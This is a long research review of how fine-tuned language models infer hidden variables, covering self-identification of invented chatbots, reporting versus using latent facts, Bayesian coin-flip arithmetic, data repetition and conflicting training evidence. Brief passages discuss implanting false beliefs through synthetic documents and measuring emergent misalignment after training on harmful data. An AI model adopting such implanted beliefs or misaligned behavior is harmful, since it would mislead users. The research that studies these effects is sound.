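Sometimes the name and the evidence appear in separate stages of training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) invented three chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of the behavior. They did not give control models this training. The hidden variable is which chatbot would produce a given set of replies.

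In the first experiment, the researchers put up to ten replies by one chatbot in the prompt, then asked the model for its own name and behavior. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent with no examples. The experiment failed with the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's replies made the name Axolotl less likely. GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the three. As expected, the control models could not name the chatbots, because they weren't trained on text about them.

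The second experiment put the evidence in the training data too. Over seven rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the models on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels, from 30–40 percent in the first round to over 90 percent in the last. The training data never mentioned Axolotl or described the rule. After four rounds, half of the words in GPT-4o's replies began with vowels, a level the control model reached only after seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference from its control.

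GPT-4o's statements about itself changed in a different way. It called itself Axolotl more often until the second round, then less often, apart from a brief rise in the fifth. From the sixth round on, it used the name less than before this training began. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions as it learned new material. To check, they could have asked it at each round how Axolotl behaves. If it still answered correctly, forgetting would not explain why it used the name less.

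The controls leave other explanations open. Comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the descriptions shows that the name came from them, but not that the model chose the name because of its new behavior. After the first round, GPT-4o also called itself Pangolin more often, although nothing in the training resembled Pangolin. Axolotl also begins with a vowel, so training on words that begin with vowels could make the name more likely even if the model inferred nothing about its identity. The first letter can't be the whole explanation, because Albatross also begins with a vowel and became less common after the first round. A stronger control would swap the names in the descriptions, so that Pangolin is the chatbot that uses words that begin with vowels. The words and the amount of training would stay the same, and a model that had inferred its identity from its behavior should now call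 itself Pangolin.

### Using z without stating it

In its later rounds, GPT-4o behaves according to z without naming it. A model may fail to name z because of how the question is asked, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean it has learned only a habit.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 900 recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes. When asked what it would put in a dish, the fine-tuned model left out all five ingredients 90 percent of the time, up from 4 percent before fine-tuning. But when asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use that it would avoid, it named only 0.16 of the five on average, down from 0.48 before fine-tuning. Adding 20 training examples that listed the banned ingredients did not help.

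To state the hidden variable, the model has to name the five ingredients that training made it less likely to mention. Multiple choice would be fairer than free text, because the model could answer with a letter. Training also changed how the model described other people's cooking. When asked what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five ingredients in 93 percent of its answers before training and 36 percent afterward. This suggests a shortcut, in which the model suppresses the five words wherever they might occur.

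Agarwal argues that the model could still access the rule, because it was 87.8 percent accurate at predicting which of the ingredients it would use, compared with 77.4 percent for guessing from each ingredient's overall frequency. However, garlic was missing from only 19 percent of the recipes in this comparison. A model that avoided all five ingredients in over 90 percent of its recipes could not have written these recipes, so the 87.8 percent figure is poor evidence about the trained model.

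Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence, in *Introspection Adapters*, that a model can contain information it doesn't report. They fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different behaviors, such as making errors only when correcting spelling. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behavior. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their behavior less than 10 percent of the time. With it, models with behaviors not used in the adapter's training did so 37.7 percent of the time at the smallest size and 77.3 percent at the largest. These new behaviors came from the same broad categories as those used in training, which helps the adapter guess. But all the models shared the same adapter, so the differences between correct descriptions must have come from the fine-tuned weights.

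Betley and other researchers found that fine-tuned models can describe behaviors they were never trained to report. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that a rank-1 adapter, which changes each weight matrix it modifies by the product of two vectors, is enough to produce this ability. Because such a simple change can produce both a behavior and a description of it, an accurate description does not prove that the model reasoned elaborately about its training data.

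### Stating z without using it

A model's statement about itself may also be accurate for reasons unrelated to its own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behavior with measurements of it, and concludes that the models have a general theory of how AI models behave, not knowledge of themselves in particular. Asking a model specifically about itself did not make its predictions more accurate. A fine-tuned model that correctly calls itself cautious may be repeating descriptions of chatbots from its pretraining data. To check for this, researchers can ask the same question of a copy fine-tuned to behave the opposite way. If both copies call themselves cautious, the answer did not come from fine-tuning.

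Models that are better at stating hidden rules also tend to be better at using them. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested whether models could discover the hidden rules of text games by playing them. Across 48 combinations of model and game, the rank correlation between how well models stated the rules and how efficiently they played was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for human players. Some of this correlation may only reflect that stronger models do better in general. The models also learned the rules in context, without fine-tuning.

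Parity Learning compares Llama 3 8B and 70B models, each trained on 384,000 examples. The 8B model was better at stating a variable's value, but the 70B model was better at using it to fill in text or choose a branch of a program. If both skills depended only on how well a model had learned the values, the same model should have done better on both. The larger model may be better at programming in general, which would help it on the second kind of task even if it knew fewer values.

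*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem with claims that researchers implanted directly, such as the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. To test whether Llama 3.3 70B would use this claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Mechanistic editing, which alters selected weights to change a stored fact, often implanted one aspect of a claim but left the model unable to apply it more widely. Training on thousands of varied documents usually worked much better, though the results were not always consistent. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

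For City 50337, the corresponding failure would be answering "Paris" but choosing a Japanese dish. Researchers can't detect this from scores averaged over many questions. They would need to check, within each run, whether a model that names the wrong city also chooses that city's food.

### A benchmark that separates reporting from use

It is difficult to compare a model's ability to state the hidden variable with its ability to use it, because the questions that test each usually differ in wording and difficulty. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) addresses this with JGateBench, a benchmark that asks five questions about the same text. In its main version, the hidden variable is the language of a short passage. The passage is in the prompt, so the model doesn't learn this variable in training, and the results aren't direct evidence about inference of hidden variables during fine-tuning.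 The design could be adapted to study that.

Each prompt begins with a table that assigns symbols to languages, followed by the passage, which might be in Japanese.

| Condition | What the model has to do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Continue the passage | Using the language without naming it |
| Report | Name the language | Stating z |
| Flexible | Give the symbol for the language | Using z in a new operation |
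| Control | Say whether the passage has a question mark | Neither |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its symbol | The operation alone |

All five conditions include the table of symbols because it contains the names of the languages. When Mazaheri removed the table from some conditions, the main effect grew by 26 percent only because the answer then appeared in some prompts but not others.

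Qwen3.6-27B answered at least 94 percent of the questions correctly in the last four conditions. In each, a simple classifier could identify the language from the model's internal state, even in the control, where the model didn't need it. Mazaheri then replaced the internal state at one layer with an average over other prompts from the same condition. Accuracy on naming the language fell from 98 to 38 percent, while accuracy on giving its symbol fell by only 12 points and accuracy on the control rose slightly. Naming the language evidently depended on this layer much more than using the language did. This comparison covers one model and one kind of hidden variable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a related difference between detecting and naming a concept that researchers had injected into a model.

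In a version for City 50337, researchers would fine-tune the model on distances as before, then begin every test prompt with a table that assigns symbols to five cities. They would ask for the city's name in one question and its symbol in another. In a third, they would tell the model to treat City 50337 as Tokyo and give Tokyo's symbol. If the model failed the third question, it could not do the lookup even with the city supplied, so its failure to give the symbol for Paris on the second question would be little evidence about whether it had located the city.

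## How the effect grows with the number of examples

The tests described so far compare models after training has finished. A dose-response curve requires either several models trained on different amounts of data or one model tested repeatedly during training. The dose here is the number of examples that support the same value of z. (Changing the ratio of opposed examples, or diluting harmful data with harmless data, changes what the evidence supports as well as how much of it there is.)

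If the model accumulates evidence about the hidden variable z, the log-odds it assigns to the true value should rise steadily with each new example. A jump after a few examples means either that those examples were very informative or that training changed something simpler than a belief about z, such as the model's tendency to answer. If repeating old examples raises the log-odds as much as adding new ones, the effect depends on the amount of training rather than the amount of information.

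To distinguish these patterns, researchers need to know how much information each example carries. The Locations task is poorly suited to this because each example carries so much information. Paris and Brussels are about 260 kilometers apart, so if the known cities lie in random directions, their distances to the two differ by about 165 kilometers on average. The added noise covers a range of 400 kilometers. A single distance from Paris therefore rules out Brussels about four times in ten, and ten distances almost always do. A Bayesian learner would be nearly certain after seeing a small fraction of the 500 known cities, and its curve would be flat after that. Each example in the Coins task carries very little information, and the amount is easy to calculate.

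### How many flips it takes

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, and both are equally likely at the start. In n flips, the number of heads averages 0.7n or 0.8n, with a standard deviation of √(0.21n) = 0.458√n or √(0.16n) = 0.4√n. When n is large, both distributions are close to normal. If we put the dividing line c standard deviations from each average, the two averages must be far enough apart that

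0.1n = c(0.458 + 0.4)√n, which gives n = 73.7c².

An error rate of 10 percent corresponds to c = 1.28, so n is about 121. The exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots* gives 122. Reducing the error rate to 5 percent takes 200 flips.

Log-odds give a similar answer. A head adds ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.134, to the log-odds of the 0.8 coin, and a tail subtracts ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.405. If the coin really is the 0.8 coin, the average flip adds

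0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405 ≈ 0.026 nats,

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. After 122 flips the total is about 3.1, which turns even odds into a posterior probability of 0.96. This is higher than 90 percent because it describes a typical sample, whereas 90 percent is how often the learner picks the right coin. The total varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 2.4, and in about 9 percent of samples it falls below zero, so that the learner picks the wrong coin.

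On average, the log-odds rise in a straight line, which becomes an S-shaped curve when plotted as a probability. A learner that initially gives the 0.8 coin a one-in-a-thousand chance needs about 268 flips to reach even odds. The probability rises from 10 to 90 percent within 171 flips, which would look like a sudden jump on a graph covering several thousand flips. Researchers should therefore plot log-odds before concluding that a model learned something suddenly.

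### What the Coins models learned

Each coin had 1,500 training documents, and each document depended on one flip. The documents used 15 kinds of prompt, such as a program that prints "success" if the flip matches a bet. The researchers fixed the proportion of heads instead of flipping the coins at random, so a 0.8 coin landed heads in exactly 80 of the 100 documents for each kind of prompt. Training went through the whole set four times.

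After the first pass, a Bayesian learner that knew the coin's bias was either 0.7 or 0.8 would be nearly certain which it was, with log-odds of about 39. The models fell far short of this, because they preferred 0.8 whichever coin they had trained on, and only the strength of that preference differed.

The researchers classified 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly, which shows that the models combined many documents, but not how many. A 95 percent confidence interval for this result runs from about 73 to 99 percent, and an ideal learner could reach the low end of that range with only 28 flips. The fixed proportions also make the task slightly easier than the calculation assumes, because a model that learned the reply frequencies for a single prompt from its 100 documents would know the bias exactly. *Connecting the Dots* did not measure how many examples the models needed and left that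 question to future work.

GPT-3.5's other answers suggest that lack of evidence was not its main problem. It did no better than the baseline at distinguishing biased coins from fair ones, although by the same approximation about 15 flips are enough for a 0.8 coin and 38 for a 0.7 coin. GPT-4 did very well on this question after the same training. A score may therefore stay low as the number of examples grows because the model can't answer the question well, whatever it has learned.

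Training also made the models overestimate the probability of heads, at about 0.97 for the 0.8 coin and 0.82 for the 0.7 coin. This could explain why even the models trained on the 0.7 coin preferred to answer 0.8, which was closer to the probability they had learned. Scoring the answers against the learned probabilities instead of the true ones gave inconclusive results, with written definitions of the coins matching better for GPT-4 and worse for GPT-3.5.

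### New examples against repeated ones

The most informative version of a dose-response experiment varies the number of different examples while keeping the number of weight updates the same. One model trains once on many examples, while another trains many times on a few. The table applies this design to the coin, starting from even odds and with one flip per update. The last column describes a learner that treats each repeat of a flip as a new flip.

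| Training data | Updates | Probability of 0.8 under Bayes' rule | Probability of 0.8 if copies count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flips, 8 of them heads | 10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The same 10 flips, 12 times | 120 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 120 different flips, 96 of them heads | 120 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Gradient descent keeps changing the weights on each copy, as it did with the repeated documents about Town 318.

The Coins data are unsuitable for this test as they stand. They contain only 120 distinct documents, so a second document in which a coin lands heads looks the same as a copy of the first. Because the proportions are fixed, four passes over 1,500 documents also show the model each distinct document as many times as one pass over 6,000. Even an ideal learner would need a serial number or a date on each flip to tell new flips from copies. The experimenters would also have to draw the flips at random,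 so that a small sample could be misleading.

Random sampling also limits accuracy. The best possible rule picks the right coin about 65 percent of the time from ten flips, 80 percent from 50, 90 percent from 122 and 95 percent from 200. Repeating the same ten flips in training can make a model more confident, but models trained on different samples of ten will still be right no more than about 65 percent of the time. Accuracy across runs therefore shows how much of the information in the flips the models extracted, while confidence within one run may only reflect how long the model trained.

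This design needs many training runs, because a run with one coin produces a single right or wrong choice. At 80 percent accuracy, a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 64 runs for each number of examples tested. Training each model on many coins would help, but the results for those coins would not be independent, because they would all depend on the same weights.

### Why repetition often helps

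In practice, models learn from repeated examples, and not only by memorizing them. One pass of gradient descent does not extract all the information in a dataset, so later passes can extract more. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* with the effective reuse rate, E(K, N). If a model makes K passes over N examples, E is how many times larger a dataset of fresh examples would have to be to give the same result in one pass. For an exact Bayesian learner, E would be 1 for any number of passes.

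For gradient descent, Yan and colleagues prove that in a class of linear regression problems E is close to K when K is small, so a second pass is worth almost as much as new data. As K increases, E levels off at a value that grows with the logarithm of N. They found the same pattern when pretraining language models, where larger datasets could be repeated more times before the benefit levelled off. In an earlier formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to pretraining results, four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much data, and sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times as much, with a limit of about 16 times. That formula doesn't account for the effect of dataset size.

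Fine-tuning can tolerate even more repetition. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that models could train on the same target data up to 64 times before overfitting. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly the comparison described above, but without a hidden variable. They fine-tuned three base models on 200 to 51,200 worked solutions for 1 to 256 passes, with one solution per update. Each set contained all the smaller ones.

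With 51,200 updates in each case, Olmo3-7B averaged 17 percent on difficult mathematics and science questions after one pass over 51,200 solutions, and 39 percent after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions. The model scored higher with the smaller set even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate for the single pass, which should have favored the larger one.

The results suggest that repetition mostly taught the model how to respond. After one pass, it finished 24 percent of its answers before running out of space, compared with about 89 percent after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. The gains stopped once the model could predict nearly every token in its training data. Further repetition then harmed the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, whose average score fell from 29 percent after 8 passes to 12 percent after 128. In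 an experiment on latent inference, a similar rise could come from learning to answer in the required format, so researchers should report the share of valid answers alongside the scores.

A model can also become better at using facts long after it has memorized them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained models on biomedical and academic facts that were mostly new to them, such as which gene an embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene. They tested the models on questions that combine two facts, such as which drug targets the gene the embryo expresses. The models memorized the separate facts within a few passes through the data, but could combine them only many passes later, if at all. At the end of training, the six models recalled at least 97 percent of the facts but correctly answered only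 5 to 18 percent of the combined questions.

A late rise on such questions can't come from new evidence, because the data stayed the same. According to Dai and colleagues, the rise often never happens because once a model has memorized the answers, the loss is too small for further training to change the weights much. A curve can therefore level off because the model fits its training data, even though much of the information about z in that data is still unused.

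Paraphrases are an intermediate case because they change the text without adding facts. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy on facts about companies rose as the researchers added paraphrases and began to level off at around three. Part of such a rise may come from longer training unless the number of updates is fixed. The same problem applies to Locations, which uses five phrasings of each distance, and a fair experiment would vary the number of phrasings separately from the number of cities.

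How well repeated data can replace new data also depends on the subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept the share of mathematics or encyclopedia text constant and varied how much of it was new. Repeated mathematics text was largely able to replace new mathematics text. Repeating the encyclopedia text twice did little damage, but heavier repetition raised the loss substantially. One possible reason is that mathematical texts share rules that a model can learn from any of them, while an encyclopedia consists largely of separate facts. If so, data produced by a single hidden variable z might behave more like mathematics, and repetition could help a model infer z.

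If a model improves when it sees the same examples repeatedly, that is only weak evidence that it isn't inferring a hidden variable. A better test is whether its performance levels off at a higher point when it trains on more distinct examples. Given enough passes over the data, a model that memorizes replies to the training prompts should reach the same level with 10 coin flips as with 1,000, but a model that infers the coin's bias should estimate it more accurately with 1,000.

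### Coin flips in a prompt

Researchers have measured belief curves for coins much more precisely when the flips are in the prompt. If every bias is equally likely at first, the exact posterior is a Beta distribution, and after t flips with h heads the probability of another head is

(1 + h) / (2 + t).

After eight heads in ten flips, this probability is 0.75. After every flip, the researchers can compare it with the probability the model gives to heads.

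Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that all the models they tested favored heads before seeing any flips. As flips accumulated, the models' predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. To see how fast the models adapted, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. The models relied more on recent flips than an exact Bayesian learner that assumed a fixed bias would. A modified rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip fitted much better, with γ between 0.31 and 0.91 depending on the model.

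With this rule, the total weight of all past flips can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Even at γ = 0.91, that is only about 11 flips, far too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8 reliably. A model that discounted evidence this strongly would have a dose-response curve that levels off early, however many new flips it saw. (Discounting makes sense for a coin that changes, so a constant coin might have produced higher values.)

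*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 flips of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Most models' estimates moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones frequently moved too far toward 0 or 1. The smaller models also gave visibly different curves when the flips arrived one per turn instead of all together, so part of the deviation came from how the flips were presented. The researchers measured only the probability of heads on the next flip. Two learners can agree on that number while one is far more certain of it than the other, so this test can't verify the whole posterior.

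The overshoot in the larger models resembles that of the fine-tuned Coins models, but there is no evidence of a common cause. A model reading a prompt has all the flips available at once and processes them with a skill it learned earlier. In fine-tuning, each flip changes the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate, and is then no longer available. Results from the two methods can differ widely. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at Coins with up to 200 documents in its prompt, although 200 random flips would let an ideal learner tell 0.7 from 0.8 with 95 percent accuracy. After fine-tuning, it performed above the baseline on most of the Coins questions.

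Copies are also easier to recognize within a prompt than across training batches. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) trained small models on prompts that contained several instructions for one hidden task, and varied the number of instructions separately from the number of different wordings. In one version of the training data, all the instructions in a prompt were identical, so ten gave no more evidence about the task than one. Models with the same architecture learned to count the evidence differently depending on how the instructions in their training data were related. A model can do this because the copies appear together in the prompt, whereas ordinary gradient descent doesn't compare an example with those in earlier batches.

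Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, come closer to a theory of the training curve itself. They trained small transformers from scratch on a limited set of tasks, such as estimating the contents of an urn from a series of draws. The models could use a general method that works for any urn or a memorized list of the urns in their training data. After N training steps, the formula for the log-odds of memorizing over the general method is

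log-odds = g N^(1 − a) ΔL − C,

where ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the loss, C is a penalty for its greater complexity, and g and a are constants fitted to the models' behavior. If a were 0.5, it would take four times as many steps to double the first term. With just three fitted constants, the formula predicted the behavior of the trained models very closely.

In this theory, evidence accumulates with diminishing returns, and behavior changes quickly when the two methods are about equally probable. Even a sharp change during training is therefore compatible with gradual updating. Performance on new tasks can also fall with more training, as the model switches from the general method to the memorized one. But the theory's hypotheses are two ways of solving a task rather than two values of a hidden fact, and no one has shown that fine-tuning a pretrained model on Coins or Locations follows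 the same formula.

### How the curves can mislead

Drawing a dose-response curve takes the least compute if you save copies of one model during a single training run, but this confounds the number of examples with the learning rate. Most schedules lower the learning rate toward the end of the run, so late examples change the weights less than early ones, and the curve flattens even if every example carries the same information.

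Changing the learning-rate schedule to allow longer training creates another difference between runs. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of how to prevent emergent misalignment, the single-pass runs used a learning rate that fell steadily from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, while longer runs used a constant rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rates add up to roughly the same total over the first pass, but by the end of that pass the single-pass model has almost stopped changing, while the other is still training at its full rate. *BLOCK-EM* does not rely on comparing the two. Kopiczko and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for every combination of number of examples and number of passes, each with its own complete schedule.

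The learning rate schedule also affects how much repeating the data helps. In Yan and colleagues' regression problem, the benefit of repetition keeps growing with the size of the dataset if the learning rate is constant. If the learning rate decays suitably, a single pass already comes within a constant factor of the best possible result, so further passes can improve it only by a limited amount.

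Two datasets with the same number of examples can produce different training losses, so a difference between their curves of effect against number of examples may only mean that the model learned one dataset faster. One remedy is to plot the effect against training loss as well. When Zhang and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment, harmful behavior on unrelated questions usually increased roughly logarithmically as the loss fell.

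Measurements taken after the effect has saturated can't show how it grew. In supervised fine-tuning on harmful data, Askin and colleagues measured average misalignment rates of 31.9, 33.0 and 33.5 percent after one, two and three passes. Nearly all of the effect had appeared by the end of the first pass, so it could have accumulated gradually or jumped early. Distinguishing the two would require measurements during the first pass or much smaller datasets.

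The scoring method can make a gradual change look sudden or hide it. Askin and colleagues counted a reply as misaligned if a judge model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. If harmful training lowered typical alignment ratings steadily from 60 to 20, the misalignment rate would hardly change at first, then rise quickly as the ratings fell past 30. In Coins, scoring each model only by its preferred answer would have hidden the effect entirely.

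An apparent jump in behavior may also have no clear counterpart inside the model. *An Emergent Mirage* traced an apparently instant realignment largely to response length. It also looked for signs of the change in the gradients and the fine-tuned weights. Some signals changed at particular points, but those points did not reliably coincide with the change in behavior.

Averaging over runs can make sudden changes look gradual. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small Qwen model, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the data, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the models split into two groups, one still near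 zero and the other at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all the models scored about 25 percent or higher.

The average score would rise smoothly through the middle, where few individual models scored close to it. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so it was not an effect of scoring. The damaged layers make this an unusual kind of fine-tuning, but the same thing could happen with a hidden variable. Suppose each run either identifies City 50337 or learns nothing about it, and the share of successful runs rises from 10 to 50 to 90 percent as the researchers add examples. The average would look like a belief growing steadily stronger, although no model held an intermediate belief. Plotting every run separately would show whether each model learned gradually or more of the runs succeeded.

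## Training on conflicting evidence

In most of the experiments described so far, every training example supports the same value of the hidden variable z. If half of the distances for City 50337 instead come from Paris and half from Tokyo, no single city fits them all, and the model's answers depend on how training weighs the two sets. A learner that updates a belief takes into account how much evidence supports each city, how independent that evidence is and how reliable its sources are, while a learner that follows frequency gives each answer in proportion to how often it appears in the training data.

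### Predictions for 50/50 and 80/20

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each document just names Paris or Tokyo, and its source names the right city with probability r. Each document then shifts the log-odds by ln [r / (1 − r)] toward the city it names, which is 0.41 when r is 0.6 and 2.20 when r is 0.9. Take n independent documents of equal reliability, with a fraction p of them naming Paris. Starting from even odds,

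log-odds of Paris = n (2p − 1) ln [r / (1 − r)].

This is zero for any n when the split is even, but grows in proportion to n when the split is 80/20, while the frequency stays at 80 percent. In the table, sources are right 60 percent of the time unless another figure is given.

| Documents naming Paris and Tokyo | Probability of Paris, belief updating | Probability of Paris, following frequency |
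|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5, or 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 80 and 20 | Over 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 8 copies of one document, and 2 separate ones | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 8, and 2 from sources that are right 90% of the time | 0.24 | 0.80 |

An even split can't distinguish the two learners. The last two rows do it best, because there the learners favor different cities.

The test question also has to be in a format that was not used in training. If 80 percent of the documents complete "City 50337 is" with "Paris", the loss pushes the model toward giving "Paris" a probability of 0.8, even if the model is certain that the city is Paris. That certainty would show only on another kind of question, such as what people eat in City 50337.

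### Two contradictory facts trained together

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four language models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. The researchers then gave each model the start of a biography and measured the probability it gave each version. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on only one biography per person.

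| Model | First version | Second version | First version, trained without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

These averages could also arise if a model strongly favored one version for half of the people and the other version for the rest. That seems to have been uncommon, because each version was among the model's two most likely continuations in 74 to 89 percent of prompts. Each version also ranked first in at least one of five phrasings for 49 percent of the people with GPT-2 XL and about two thirds with the other models.

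Pham and colleagues conclude that the models kept two facts that they could recall independently. The change in answers between phrasings only weakly supports this, because a model with a single, evenly balanced estimate would also switch answers when the wording slightly favored one. Belief updating and frequency both predict near-equal probabilities for an even split, so this result does not distinguish them. The prompts also closely resembled the training text, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. A more informative version would use splits of 8 to 2 and 80 to 20, then ask about something that can be inferred from the university, such as the city where the person lived as a student.

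### Coherent and random errors

Conflicting evidence can still favor one answer over its rivals, or it can favor none. Suppose half of the distances for City 50337 are true distances from Paris and the rest are random. A true distance can take only four or five values, while a random one can take about 180. For a Bayesian learner that allows for both kinds, each true distance that doesn't fit Tokyo therefore favors Paris over Tokyo by a factor of about 40. The random distances favor no city consistently, so the learner should settle on Paris. If the other half are all distances from Tokyo instead, the evidence for the two cities balances. A model that updates its beliefs this way should find the right answer much more easily when the errors are random than when they are coherent.

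Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, seems at first to find this pattern. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions, some of them wrong. In the coherent condition, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. In the random condition, the errors followed no rule. The table shows how often the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, gave a correct solution a higher average probability per token than a wrong one.

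| Correct and wrong solutions in training | Coherent errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 47% | 80% |
| 40/60 | 28% | not reported |
| 30/70 | 15% | not reported |
| 20/80 | 10% | 64% (one run) |
| 10/90 | not reported | 60% |

When the errors are coherent, the model follows the majority. Krestnikov attributes the slight shortfall at 50/50 to the false solutions being shorter. The percentages are shares of comparisons, not probabilities of the truth. The model follows frequency only roughly, because a model that reproduced the training frequencies exactly would prefer the wrong solution in every comparison when 40% of the training solutions were correct and 60% were wrong.

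With random errors, models appear to favor the correct answer even when wrong solutions outnumber correct ones nine to one in the training data. Krestnikov warns that this can be an artifact of comparing the correct answer with one error at a time. Suppose that 20 percent of the solutions to a problem are correct and the errors in the rest take six equally common forms. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 20 percent and each error about 13 percent. The correct answer then wins every comparison, although the model gives wrong answers a total probability of 80 percent.

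The remedy is to add up the probability of every error that could have occurred:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(errorᵢ)].

On a corpus where each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a model that follows frequency scores 50 percent on this measure, no matter how many forms the errors take. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent, compared with 87 percent when solutions were compared one at a time. Smaller models scored below 50 percent, partly because they assigned probability to errors that never occurred in training. For the small model in the table, the share at 50/50 was 50.2 percent, so its 80 percent in the table is not evidence of a preference for truth.

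The paper's first version relied on the flawed comparison. When its main experiment increased the number of false rules from one to two, the correct solution's success rate rose from 47 to 79 percent, but its share remained at 48 percent, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. Larger models still show a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one a share of 36 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from frequency alone.

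Predictable errors removed this advantage. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55 percent when the error was chosen at random and 43 percent when a visible digit in the problem determined it. The drop may reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a shift toward the false answers, because the correct answer was still more probable than the error the digit determined.

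These models had no pretraining and no hidden fact to infer, so the results are weak evidence about whether a fine-tuned model would identify Paris. The same measurement problem applies to fine-tuned models, though. If half of the documents named Paris and the others named fifty different cities, a model that only followed frequency would name Paris more often than any other city. Researchers should therefore compare Paris with all the wrong cities combined, and include a condition in which the wrong documents all name the same city.

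### Tags that mark reliable sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can teach a model to weigh sources by their reliability by marking statements with meaningless tags. They took the names of 4,000 famous people and replaced most of them with random aliases. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag, a random six-character string. Separate documents asked and answered questions about the alias, such as what xyz did (queen).

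The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B in two stages. Each definition linked an alias to a person and carried either a reliable or an unreliable tag. The answers about an alias were always true of the person in its definition if the tag was reliable, and never true if it was unreliable. For example, an alias defined as Socrates with the unreliable tag might belong to someone who lived in the United Kingdom.

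| Stage | Definitions | Questions and answers in training | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag | Agree with the definition | 25% |
| 1 | Unreliable tag | Contradict the definition | 25% |
| 1 | None | About an alias | 10% |
| 1 | None | About the real name | 10% |
| 2 | Reliable tag | None | 8% |
| 2 | Unreliable tag | None | 8% |
| 2 | New tag | None | 8% |
| Neither | None | None | 6% |

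In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on five of the six questions about each person and tested it on the sixth. Compared with having no definition, definitions with the reliable tag improved the model's answers, and those with the unreliable tag made them slightly worse. An ideal learner would have nearly ignored the unreliable definitions, since knowing that someone is not Socrates barely narrows down who it is. The researchers suggest that the model absorbed some of these definitions because the alias and the name occur close together.

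The main result comes from the second stage, which contained only definitions, all for new people. The researchers then asked the model about these people and scored its answers as if every definition were true. The model did better when the definition had the reliable tag, which the researchers describe as internalizing those definitions more. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on the first stage changed how the model learned from the second.

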